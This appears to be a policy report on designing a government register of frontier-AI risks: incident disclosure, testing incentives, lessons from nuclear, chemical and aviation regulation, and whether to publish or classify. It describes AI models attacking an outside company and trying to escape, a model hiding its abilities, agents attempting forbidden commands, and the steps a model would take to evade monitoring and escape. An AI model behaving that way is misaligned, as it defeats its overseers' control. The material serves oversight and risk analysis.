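Government intelligence could fill some of the gaps, but the companies' own answers would be harder to make comparable. SB 53 asks developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. As an analysis for the California Assembly pointed out, it doesn't prescribe standards for the disclosures.

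Suppose two companies test equally capable models on the same simulated attack, and each model succeeds in 10% of attempts. One company reports that rate. The other reports how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, if the attempts are independent. Both figures are accurate, but a register that copied them would make one model look far more dangerous than the other. The law should at least require developers to report the number of attempts, the tools the model had and whether its filters were on.

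SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to search for hazards outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A company that has never tested whether its model can manipulate people has nothing to disclose about manipulation. Signatories of the EU's Code have to search more widely, although officials can't easily tell how thoroughly a company searched.

### Proposals for fuller reporting

SB 53 came out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, described SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because companies' disclosures would give lawmakers more evidence. Singer's group wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to test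 companies' claims.

OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, has also asked for changes. In August 2026 it proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The law would then cover models like those that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI's definition covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. A model that tried to escape but stayed inside the company's own network probably wouldn't count, although that information would be useful in a register. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the objection that stricter rules could be harder for smaller competitors to afford.

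Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to share safety-critical information with other companies and civil society as well as with government. Another developer might recognise a problem that officials would miss, and could check its own models for it the same day.

The researcher Alejandro Ortega proposed a stricter regime for national security in 2025. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would have to make a written case that it didn't endanger national security. The developer would also have to notify a government agency of any incident within 24 hours, and the agency could help change the company's security procedures. A day is too short to explain what went wrong, so a register should mark any entry based on such a notice as provisional. Ortega's regime also starts at deployment, so it would miss an attack by a model that only the company can use.

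For a register, the most useful addition would be reports of near misses, incidents that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The law would need to separate serious near misses from minor ones. Otherwise, if agents misbehaved as often as they did in AISI's July tests, a developer that ran many thousands of tests could overwhelm Cal OES with reports of agents that tried a forbidden command and failed. A sensible rule might require a full report within 24 hours whenever a model reached systems outside the company, and only a monthly count of attempts that the company's own controls stopped.

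### Would compulsory reporting make companies look less hard?

A duty to disclose dangers can discourage a company from looking for them. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of revealing a problem that would delay a launch and cost the company $50 million. If the company must act on what it finds but may skip the test, running it costs $6 million on average ($1 million plus a tenth of $50 million). Skipping it costs the company nothing until something goes wrong, and other people may then bear much of the damage.

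The obvious remedy is to make certain tests compulsory. A register could list them, much as Ofcom's risk profiles set out which harms platforms should consider. But the list would cover only known hazards, and a company could run the tests half-heartedly. AISI found that models score higher when testers improve their tools, so a developer that didn't want a high score could skip that work.

Small fines make the problem worse. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that just qualifies as large. Illinois can charge up to $3 million for repeat violations (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Ofcom can fine a platform 10% of its revenue. If filing a report would cost a developer $20 million in lost sales, California's fine alone wouldn't persuade it to file, although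 it might file to avoid the scandal of getting caught.

A company can also comply while describing its reassuring tests at length and a worrying one in half a sentence. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. It would be difficult to prove that a vague summary was dishonest.

Lawyers will also worry about liability. California's complaint quotes OpenAI's own account of when it learned of the July attack as evidence of poor monitoring. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose the attack, because Hugging Face already knew, but a company whose victim hadn't noticed might decide that silence is safer. Parliament could stop officials from using a prompt and complete report as evidence when they seek a penalty, but still let them prove the same facts from other sources. It would need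 an exception for recklessness, or a company could take huge risks and then escape punishment by reporting them on time.

Trade secrets are easier to handle. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security, but they must describe what they removed, give their reasons and keep the full version for five years. A British law could require developers to send the full version to the register's author, who would decide what to publish. The author's files would then describe the weaknesses of every leading model, making the files a target for foreign spies.

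### Who checks the answers?

Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or inspect a company's records. The state is gaining expertise. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Cal OES, and Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its knowledge of AI (The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). But officials who can't see the underlying results will mostly have to trust what the companies write.

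Illinois will rely on auditors. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and officials can ask for the whole report. But the auditors will mainly check whether a company has complied with the law and kept its own safety commitments, so a company that promised little could pass easily. The audits don't start until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)), and annual audits would be too infrequent to keep a register current.

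Employees could reveal problems sooner. SB 53 protects those who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it greatly increases the number of safety problems that staff can report. However, SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

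Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation. But much of what a register should cover is dangerous without being illegal. An engineer who noticed during training that a model was hiding its abilities might have no violation to report, and would take a much bigger personal risk by speaking up than a colleague on the safety team would. A British law could protect all staff and contractors, and let them write directly to the register's author. They still couldn't report dangers that nobody inside the company had noticed.

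The best check would be a right to inspect, like the one the EU's AI Office has. With legal access to the models and the raw results, AISI wouldn't have to repeat every test. Suppose a filing contains 20 claims, two of them misleading, and AISI checks three at random. It has a 28% chance of catching at least one of the two. Over four such filings, the chance of catching the company at least once rises to 74%, so a company that expected to file for years would have good reason to be honest.

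Random checks can catch a false claim but not a test that a developer left out. AISI would also need each developer's log of every evaluation it started, including those it stopped early. An engineer who knew about an omitted test could then point out that it was missing from the log.

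## How have governments analysed hazards that industry understood first?

Regulators of nuclear reactors, chemicals and aircraft have also depended on companies that understood the hazards first. These regulators' records show what a government can find out for itself and how long it takes to convince others of the result.

### Reactors: replacing the industry's numbers

In the 1960s, the companies that built American reactors knew the designs best and were extremely optimistic about them. One danger was that a reactor might fail to shut down after a fairly routine disturbance, such as a loss of the water supply that helps cool it. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that General Electric put the odds of this at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser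 to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

In 1965, the US Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) researchers estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill perhaps 45,000 people, but they couldn't say how likely it was. The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, didn't publish the estimate. It released the work in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

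By then the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate both the probabilities and the consequences of accidents. Some of its leaders wanted reassurance more than information. One commissioner, James Ramey, said of the proposed study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Only about ten of them worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose regulatory work the NRC took over in 1975. The rest came from universities, national laboratories and companies, including Boeing. The team examined the designs of two plants that were about to start operating. They also collected failure records for pumps and valves from other industries, because reactors hadn't run for long enough to provide all the data.

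### One accident, step by step

The study combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. For a large break in a cooling pipe, the tree runs as follows:

1. Does the plant have electric power? If it doesn't, none of the other safety systems can operate.
2. Does the emergency cooling system put water back into the reactor? If it doesn't, the core melts.
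3. Do the systems that remove radioactivity from the air inside the building work?
4. Does the containment building hold?

Each route through the tree is an accident sequence. Its probability is the chance of the pipe break multiplied by the chance of each later success or failure.

A fault tree works backwards from one of those failures to its causes. The emergency systems need both alternating and direct current, so losing either one disables them. In the study's example, each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, so the chance of losing at least one is about two in 1,000. Alternating current fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those two probabilities. The analyst continues until every branch ends in a part with a known failure rate.

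The study estimated that a large pipe break would happen once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. It put the chance of a break followed by a failure of emergency cooling at about two in a million per year, which implies that the cooling would fail in about 2% of breaks. The analysts had noticed that a break could itself cause the cooling to fail, because some breaks could throw a piece of a pump's flywheel into the cooling system. Assuming that the two failures were independent would have made their estimate too low.

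The study added up all the sequences and estimated that a reactor would have a core melt about once in 20,000 years, which meant a chance of about one in 200 each year across the 100 reactors the AEC expected by 1980. Officials had usually thought of a major accident as a one-in-a-million event. The study also found that, in one of the two designs, small leaks were about seven times as likely as large pipe breaks to lead to a melted core.

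Another discovery was that radioactive material could escape without passing through the containment building if two valves both failed. The valves kept high-pressure water out of pipes built for about a quarter of that pressure. The first valve could fail without anyone noticing, and a monthly test would make a double failure about 20 times less likely. The advice to test monthly was useful even if the probabilities were wrong.

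The study's probabilities were very hard to check. American commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been one melt per 67 reactor-years, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none. Experience alone therefore couldn't rule out a risk 300 times higher than the study's estimate.

### A rejection and a recovery

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published a draft of *WASH-1400*, its study of reactor accidents, in August 1974. About 90 letters of comment arrived before the final version came out in October 1975. Its executive summary said that, with 100 reactors running, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that killed as many. The summary also compared this very uncertain estimate with risks such as air crashes, for which there were years of records. Critics attacked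 the summary, and Congressman Morris Udall asked for an independent group to rewrite it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead appointed seven experts in 1977 to review the whole study (Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*).

After a year's review, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the Reactor Safety Study's method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and weak treatment of failures with a common cause. They couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. They also found the study so hard to follow that outside experts had struggled to check it. Some good objections had received evasive answers or none.

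Science Applications, a contractor on the Reactor Safety Study, later argued that the study's risk estimate was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small (*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*). So even a defender of the result agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The commission said in a statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method and let staff use the numbers to compare designs. It also told staff to send the critical review to everyone known to have received the original study.

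Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had examined a different reactor design and had not predicted that exact sequence. But more than three years before the accident, it had warned the NRC that small leaks and human error mattered more than regulators thought. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this.

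The NRC's next major study, *Severe Accident Risks*, covered five plants. A first draft appeared in 1987, and the NRC changed it substantially after criticism. Two expert groups reviewed a second draft, and the final version came out in December 1990. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the study used a formal procedure for collecting expert judgements, which gave it the full uncertainty analysis that the 1975 study lacked. Bartel reports that the results were similar to the earlier ones but showed the plants to be somewhat safer. In 1995, 23 years after Rasmussen began his study, the NRC adopted a policy of using such methods in all its regulation, as far as the data allowed.

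### Chemicals: officials who write and companies that file

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) in 1985. IRIS staff wrote assessments of whether a chemical harms people and at what dose. Other EPA offices then estimated people's exposure and decided what to do. This resembles the division of work suggested earlier for AISI, which would describe hazards and leave other departments to estimate their likelihood.

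IRIS scientists relied mainly on published studies, and their assessments went through outside review and public comment (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*). The White House budget office began coordinating a further review by other agencies in 2004, and by 2009 the process had 13 steps. Congress's auditors reported in 2008 that IRIS had finished four assessments in two years and had 70 under way, which would have taken 35 years to complete at that pace.

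The longest dispute was over formaldehyde, which manufacturers use in glues and building materials. The EPA began updating its assessment in the late 1990s. In 2011 a National Academies panel criticised a draft as unclear and poorly argued, especially on leukaemia. A later panel was much more favourable, and in August 2024 the EPA concluded that inhaling formaldehyde can cause several cancers, including leukaemia. Outside review improved the document, but the update took about 25 years.

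The final assessment came shortly before IRIS lost its place in the agency. In February 2026 the head of the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, called on the government to eliminate IRIS "once and for all" (Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026)). The EPA was already closing the research office that housed IRIS. Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us* objects that political appointees must approve new projects in the replacement office.

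In a memo of 27 April, the EPA's deputy administrator moved hazard assessment to the offices that write regulations. Fotouhi (2026), in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, argued that IRIS had stacked one cautious assumption on another. This is a real problem, because doubling the safety margin at each of five uncertain steps makes the final limit 32 times stricter. Fotouhi gave the example of ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. The EPA had calculated that two sources of uncertainty alone could have made the IRIS figure five times too strict.

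The old IRIS assessments remain public, with a warning that they aren't necessarily suitable as legal limits. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advises states that have based rules on them to decide whether to keep those rules or develop their own figures. The EPA could reorganise IRIS by memo because Congress had never authorised it in law, and AISI wasn't established by an Act either.

The EU put more of the work on companies. Under REACH, a law in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must generally register it and supply safety data before selling it. Companies that make or import more must supply more data. The European Chemicals Agency checks a sample of the filings and can demand any missing data.

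This gave officials information on thousands of chemicals that they could never have tested themselves, but it was slow and the filings were often poor. The last registration deadline for chemicals already on sale was in 2018, eleven years after the law took effect. That year, German government researchers found that about a third of the filings they checked for high-volume chemicals lacked required information. The EU later raised the share of filings that its agency must check from 5% to 20%.

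REACH can also lead directly to restrictions, such as a 2023 rule that limits formaldehyde emissions from furniture starting in August 2026. By then the EPA had told its offices to reconsider their past use of IRIS assessments.

For pesticides, the EPA already has something like the European arrangement. Companies must supply extensive data, and the EPA's pesticide office uses the data to write full risk assessments. Of the chemical cases, this is probably the best model for a frontier AI register, because the company pays for the evidence and officials write the conclusions.

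Britain had lost evidence that others controlled before AISI lost access in September. When the country left the REACH system in 2021, it could no longer use the European Chemicals Agency's full database. The government told companies to file their data again with a British regulator, then postponed the deadlines because of the cost.

### The 737 MAX: a change the regulator didn't see whole

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had legal power over Boeing and employed engineers who understood aircraft, but it still misjudged MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf.

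Boeing first designed the MCAS software for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A faulty reading from one sensor could now activate it. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they didn't.

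Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react to a fault within seconds. In one of its simulator tests, a pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found that some of the employees acting for the FAA knew of this test, but that nobody told the agency. The FAA also accepted Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated for itself that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It reminded airlines of an emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The public learned of the estimate a year later. In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded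 the aircraft. It didn't return to service in the United States until late 2020.

An accurate risk estimate was therefore no use without a rule specifying what action it required. Congress later required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them. AI developers would need a similar duty, since AISI doesn't always test the version that customers get.

### What made the analysis work

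| Condition | Reactors | Chemicals | 737 MAX | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable technology | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but MCAS changed late | No |
| Duty to supply data | Yes, to get a licence | Yes under REACH; IRIS relied mainly on published studies | Yes, but Boeing left out a crucial change | Partial in the EU and some US states; none in Britain |
| In-house experts | Yes, with many contractors | Yes | Yes, but the right ones lacked the information | Yes, at AISI and CAISI |
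| Outside review | Poor in 1975, good by 1990 | Good for IRIS, but slow | Thorough only after the crashes | Good for public evidence, limited for confidential tests |

Governments already have a good supply of experts on frontier AI. These experts don't have to do all the work, since most of Rasmussen's team came from outside the AEC, but they have to know enough to reject a number like General Electric's. Britain could legislate a duty to supply data and could require outside review, though no law can make the technology stable. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American security regimes and found more gaps in compliance where elements such as authority, expertise, checks or penalties were weak.

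These precedents come from industries that change far more slowly than AI. Formaldehyde is the same today as it was in 1985. The Reactor Safety Study could spend three years on two plants because similar ones would run for decades. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow about 1,000-fold in three years. Even the Reactor Safety Study warned against applying its results to more than 100 reactors or for more than about five years. An AI register should also give each likelihood score an expiry date, probably a few months away.

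The objection applies much more strongly to the probabilities than to the trees. Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method even where data were poor, to map how accidents could unfold without having to put a number on every step. A register entry on loss of control could map an accident this way now. To escape from a company's computers and cause harm, a model would have to attempt the escape, get past the company's monitoring, break through the network controls and keep running outside. These steps will probably stay much the same, even though next year's model may be better at all of them.

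Such a tree would also show where safeguards depend on one another. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 1% of escape attempts. Both will miss the same attempt one time in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one time in 100 if they are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes. A company that treated the copies as independent would underestimate the chance of both missing an attempt by a factor of 100.

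Even if AI stopped advancing, it would still differ from a reactor because a capable model, or a criminal using one, might look for ways round a safety system, which valves and pumps don't do. Rasmussen's team couldn't find a convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage and left it out of the total. Nuclear regulators instead give operators a secret description of the attackers they must be able to resist. For many of the most serious AI risks, a register couldn't leave out deliberate action, because the harm would depend mainly on it.

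## Should the register be published or classified?

An accurate entry on deliberate misuse would help people who want to misuse AI. AISI found that some models' safeguards against biological misuse are much easier to defeat than others'. If a register named the models, customers could choose a better-defended one, but terrorists would also know which to try first. Officials could classify the register to keep it from terrorists, but then customers couldn't read it either.

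### What a public register would allow

Publication lets people outside government find mistakes. The US government published the Reactor Safety Study, so critics could show that the study had understated its uncertainty. A few reviewers with security clearances might have noticed the same problem, but a classified AI register would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier AI, because they work in universities, nonprofits and companies and have no clearance. Constantin (2026) argues in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that companies cannot publicly challenge classified tests and undisclosed thresholds. A developer with an unfair score in a secret register would have to appeal to the officials who assigned the score.

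A public register would also help organisations prepare. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as intended beneficiaries, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). A rural hospital is unlikely to employ anyone with the security clearance needed to read a classified register. But it needs to know which attacks have become easier and what to fix first, and a public web page could provide that information on the day the evidence changed.

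Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a similar case to the White House in his *CAISI Letter* (2026). CAISI had published security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and this helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd accepted that foreign states might steal American technology or sabotage models, and asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

Publishing the register would also inform voters. Ministers will use it to decide how much to spend on AI risks and how much on floods. If they left a serious risk unaddressed for three years, their opponents could use a public register to prove that they had known about it.

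### Three grounds for secrecy

The best general argument for secrecy is that officials can publish later what they withhold now, but can't take back what they have published. A register also gathers facts that are fairly harmless when scattered. An attacker who would otherwise have to read a hundred papers to find the weakest safeguards could read one table written by the best-informed people in the country.

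Even a vague warning can give someone an idea. In 2004 the journalist Alan Cullison described a 1999 memo from an al-Qaeda computer. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Developers and governments have now discussed AI and biological weapons in public for years, so another general warning would add little risk. The memo is a better reason to be careful about a danger that nobody has yet mentioned in public.

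These arguments don't justify withholding everything. Governments usually give three grounds for secrecy, and each covers different information.

| Ground | What it justifies withholding | What officials can usually publish | When the reason expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence sources | Who or what supplied the information, and details that would identify them | The conclusion, and how confident officials are | Sometimes never |
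| Trade secrets | Training methods, customer lists, designs of unreleased models | The danger, the safeguards and the test results | Often when competitors catch up |
| Help to attackers | Requests that defeat a filter, unrepaired flaws, the hardest steps in making a weapon | The kind of attack, who should prepare and how | When defenders have fixed the weakness, if they can |

The National Cyber Security Centre has shown that a government body can publish a judgement based partly on classified intelligence without revealing its sources. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, it judged that AI would almost certainly make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging over the next two years. Readers had to take some of the evidence on trust, but they could act on the judgement and later check whether it had come true.

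Trade secrets deserve protection because a company that expects officials to leak its methods will share as little as it can. But a finding can damage a company's sales without being a trade secret. For example, competitors can't copy anything from the finding that a developer's model helps novices plan dangerous laboratory work.

Whether to publish details that could help attackers depends mainly on what defenders can do with them. In the earlier example of an electricity operator, twelve groups attack, each with a 3% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 30.6%. Suppose publishing a weakness attracts six more groups. If the operator uses the warning to cut each group's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to 16.5%. If the operator can't fix the weakness, the overall chance rises to 42.2%.

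The government body should tell the operator about a flaw first and the public after the repair. Security researchers already do this with software flaws, often giving the manufacturer 90 days before they publish. But secrecy about a closed model's hacking ability shouldn't last much longer than 90 days. AISI estimates that open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months, so a hospital that heard about a new kind of attack a year late could already have been a victim.

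Test questions need protection for a different reason. AISI measures models' knowledge of biology and chemistry with two privately developed sets of questions. If it published them, developers could train on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and high scores would no longer be good evidence of that knowledge. The register's author can still publish the scores and describe the kinds of questions asked.

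British law treats these grounds differently. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, information supplied by the intelligence agencies is exempt from disclosure regardless of the public interest. When officials withhold other information on national security or commercial grounds, they must weigh the public interest in releasing it. The register's author should therefore keep intelligence and test results in separate paragraphs. Otherwise, one sentence from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, could make it much harder to release a page of results that needed no protection.

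### What Britain publishes

The British government scores national risks in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a reduced version as the National Risk Register. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee criticised this secrecy in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It wanted the government to publish the assessment's contents by default, except where national security prevented it.

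The government didn't publish the whole assessment, but it based the 2023 register much more directly on that assessment and included scenarios and scores that had previously been secret. The register still omits or merges some sensitive information. For example, an electricity company can't tell from the combined score for cyber attacks on infrastructure whether its own sector is in more danger than the railways.

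The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, showed what can go wrong when outsiders have too little chance to challenge officials. The government had planned mainly for an influenza pandemic. In 2016 it had also rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in an exercise called Alice, but the public saw the report only in 2021, after a freedom of information request. The inquiry recommended that governments publish the findings of each emergency exercise within three months, unless national security prevented it, and that outside experts challenge official plans.

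Publication alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The public register of 2017 estimated that an outbreak of a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain. Outside experts had more than two years to object before Covid-19 arrived, but the estimate didn't change. An AI register would need people whose job was to challenge its scores, since the body writing it couldn't count on volunteers.

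The government has been fairly open about AI. In October 2023, just before the Bletchley Park summit, it published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, which drew on declassified intelligence. The paper judged that until 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, but that it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. These judgements were specific enough for readers to check against later events, although readers couldn't examine the intelligence behind them.

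For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It became more open in December 2025 because it had decided the public needed data about such a fast-moving technology. But it still did not name the models in its comparison of safeguards.

AISI could instead name a model once its developer has repaired the weaknesses, or after a fixed period if the developer hasn't. The deadline would give developers a reason to make repairs quickly, but it would need an exception for models that nobody can repair, such as open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

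### The framework that Washington won't release

The June order classified the NSA's tests but didn't require the White House either to publish the surrounding framework or to keep it secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would get the details.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It was still unreleased when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit.

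The Office of the National Cyber Director refused the request in a letter of 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The table shows the office's reasons.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber security information; privilege |
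| A draft executive order from May | 7 | Privilege, which covers legal advice and internal deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; commercial confidentiality |

The commercial claim is quite plausible for the messages, because the government says it drew the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists. The government didn't make the commercial claim for the framework. The security claim is harder to judge from outside. If the framework contains exact thresholds, a developer could train a model to score just below them, and a foreign state might learn which abilities the NSA finds hardest to defend against.

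But the letter also said that officials couldn't separate out any part for release. That is hard to believe of a seven-page procedure, since the time limit for a review or the way a company can appeal against a decision would tell an attacker almost nothing. As of 6 November, the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it had reviewed.

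The companies that the government wants to test know much more. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. They could usefully correct technical mistakes, but they could also argue for easier terms without anyone outside knowing.

More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework (Gold (2026), *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They worry that secrecy favours the largest developers, because the White House mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings (Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). A small company can't design a model to pass a review if it doesn't know the rules.

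Other critics object on principle. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) makes Protect Democracy's case that the executive is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight by Congress or the public. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that seldom agrees with Protect Democracy, complains that a hidden evaluation doesn't help outsiders tell whether a failure came from the model or from how someone used it.

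The same White House office has also influenced what the public learns from CAISI. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials behind June's pause in CAISI's public reports, according to Gizmodo. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Each decision may have good security reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether the government is protecting secrets or avoiding criticism.

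### What nuclear operators may know

American nuclear security offers a model for publishing only part of the register. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes some of its description of possible attackers, called the "design basis threat", and keeps the rest secret. The public regulation describes the attackers in general terms. They are well trained, may have help from an employee, and may use vehicle bombs or attack the plant's computers.

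The NRC gives operators the details, such as how many attackers to expect and what weapons they carry. Only people who need this information and have passed background checks may see it. Mock attackers test each power plant's guards at least once every three years, so a written plan alone is not enough.

Because the general description is public, outsiders can argue about what it omits. In 2007 the NRC decided not to require operators to defend their plants against a deliberately crashed airliner. The campaign group Public Citizen challenged that decision in court and lost in 2009, but its lawyers could argue the case without knowing how many gunmen the secret part specified.

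Congress's auditors checked the secret part because outsiders couldn't. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reported that the NRC had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The auditors found the process generally logical, but warned that the changes made it look as if the NRC had considered what operators could afford to defend against instead of what terrorists might do. The public would probably never have heard of this without a public report from auditors with access.

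A regulator could publish a rule that frontier AI developers must be able to stop a well-funded criminal group from stealing a model, then tell each developer privately which methods such groups use. This would work well for theft because there are only a few leading developers, and they also want to prevent it.

Sharing the details with developers would work less well for risks from the model itself. Knowing the details of a mock attack can only help a nuclear operator defend itself, but a developer that knows exactly how officials test for deception could train its model to behave well in those tests and learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. The regulator should therefore share its findings but keep some of its methods secret.

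### Four designs

A register could be public, secret or partly public. These options differ in who can use the register, who can check it and how someone could abuse it.

| Design | Who can use it | Who can check it | Likely misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Everyone | Everyone, though only against evidence fit to publish | Attackers look for weak points; the author leaves out whatever can't be published |
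| Public with a secret annex | Everyone uses the main text; officials and selected recipients use the annex | Everyone checks the published reasoning; cleared reviewers check the rest | Ministers move embarrassing findings into the annex |
| Shared with cleared companies | Developers and large infrastructure operators | Officials and the same companies | Large companies gain an advantage over small ones and lobby for softer entries |
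| Fully secret | Ministers and a few officials | People inside government | Officials hide mistakes, or cite scores that nobody else can examine |

Sharing the whole register with cleared companies may combine the disadvantages of publishing it and classifying it. Suppose each reader has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the register in a given year. With 50 readers, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. With 1,000 readers, who could come from just a few dozen developers, banks and power companies, it is 63%. Foreign spies would then probably get the register, and small hospitals still wouldn't have access to it.

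A public register with a secret annex is the best of the four options if the annex stays small. The author could give each recipient only the part of the annex it needs, which would limit the damage from a leak. The public text should mark every omission, give the reason for it and set a review date. An omission made for commercial reasons might come up for review when the company releases the model, while one that protects an informant might come up after many years.

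The author should also publish how many findings are in the annex on each ground. If the number withheld for national security doubled in the month of a trade negotiation, members of Parliament would know to ask why. The author might have to round the number withheld to protect intelligence, because an exact count could sometimes reveal a new source.

### An entry on biological misuse

Biological risks are a hard case for publication because defenders respond slowly. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a new vaccine takes months at best, and nobody can alter a virus's biology to make it safer. Details that help attackers therefore stay dangerous for much longer than in cyber security.

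The public part of an entry could still contain a lot. It could state that some models help people without scientific training to plan laboratory work with viruses, and give the result of AISI's study, which is already public. It could add that safeguards vary widely between companies, that people can remove them from open-weight models, and that the worst plausible outcome is catastrophic. It could also give the author's confidence in each statement and list the kinds of evidence that would change it.

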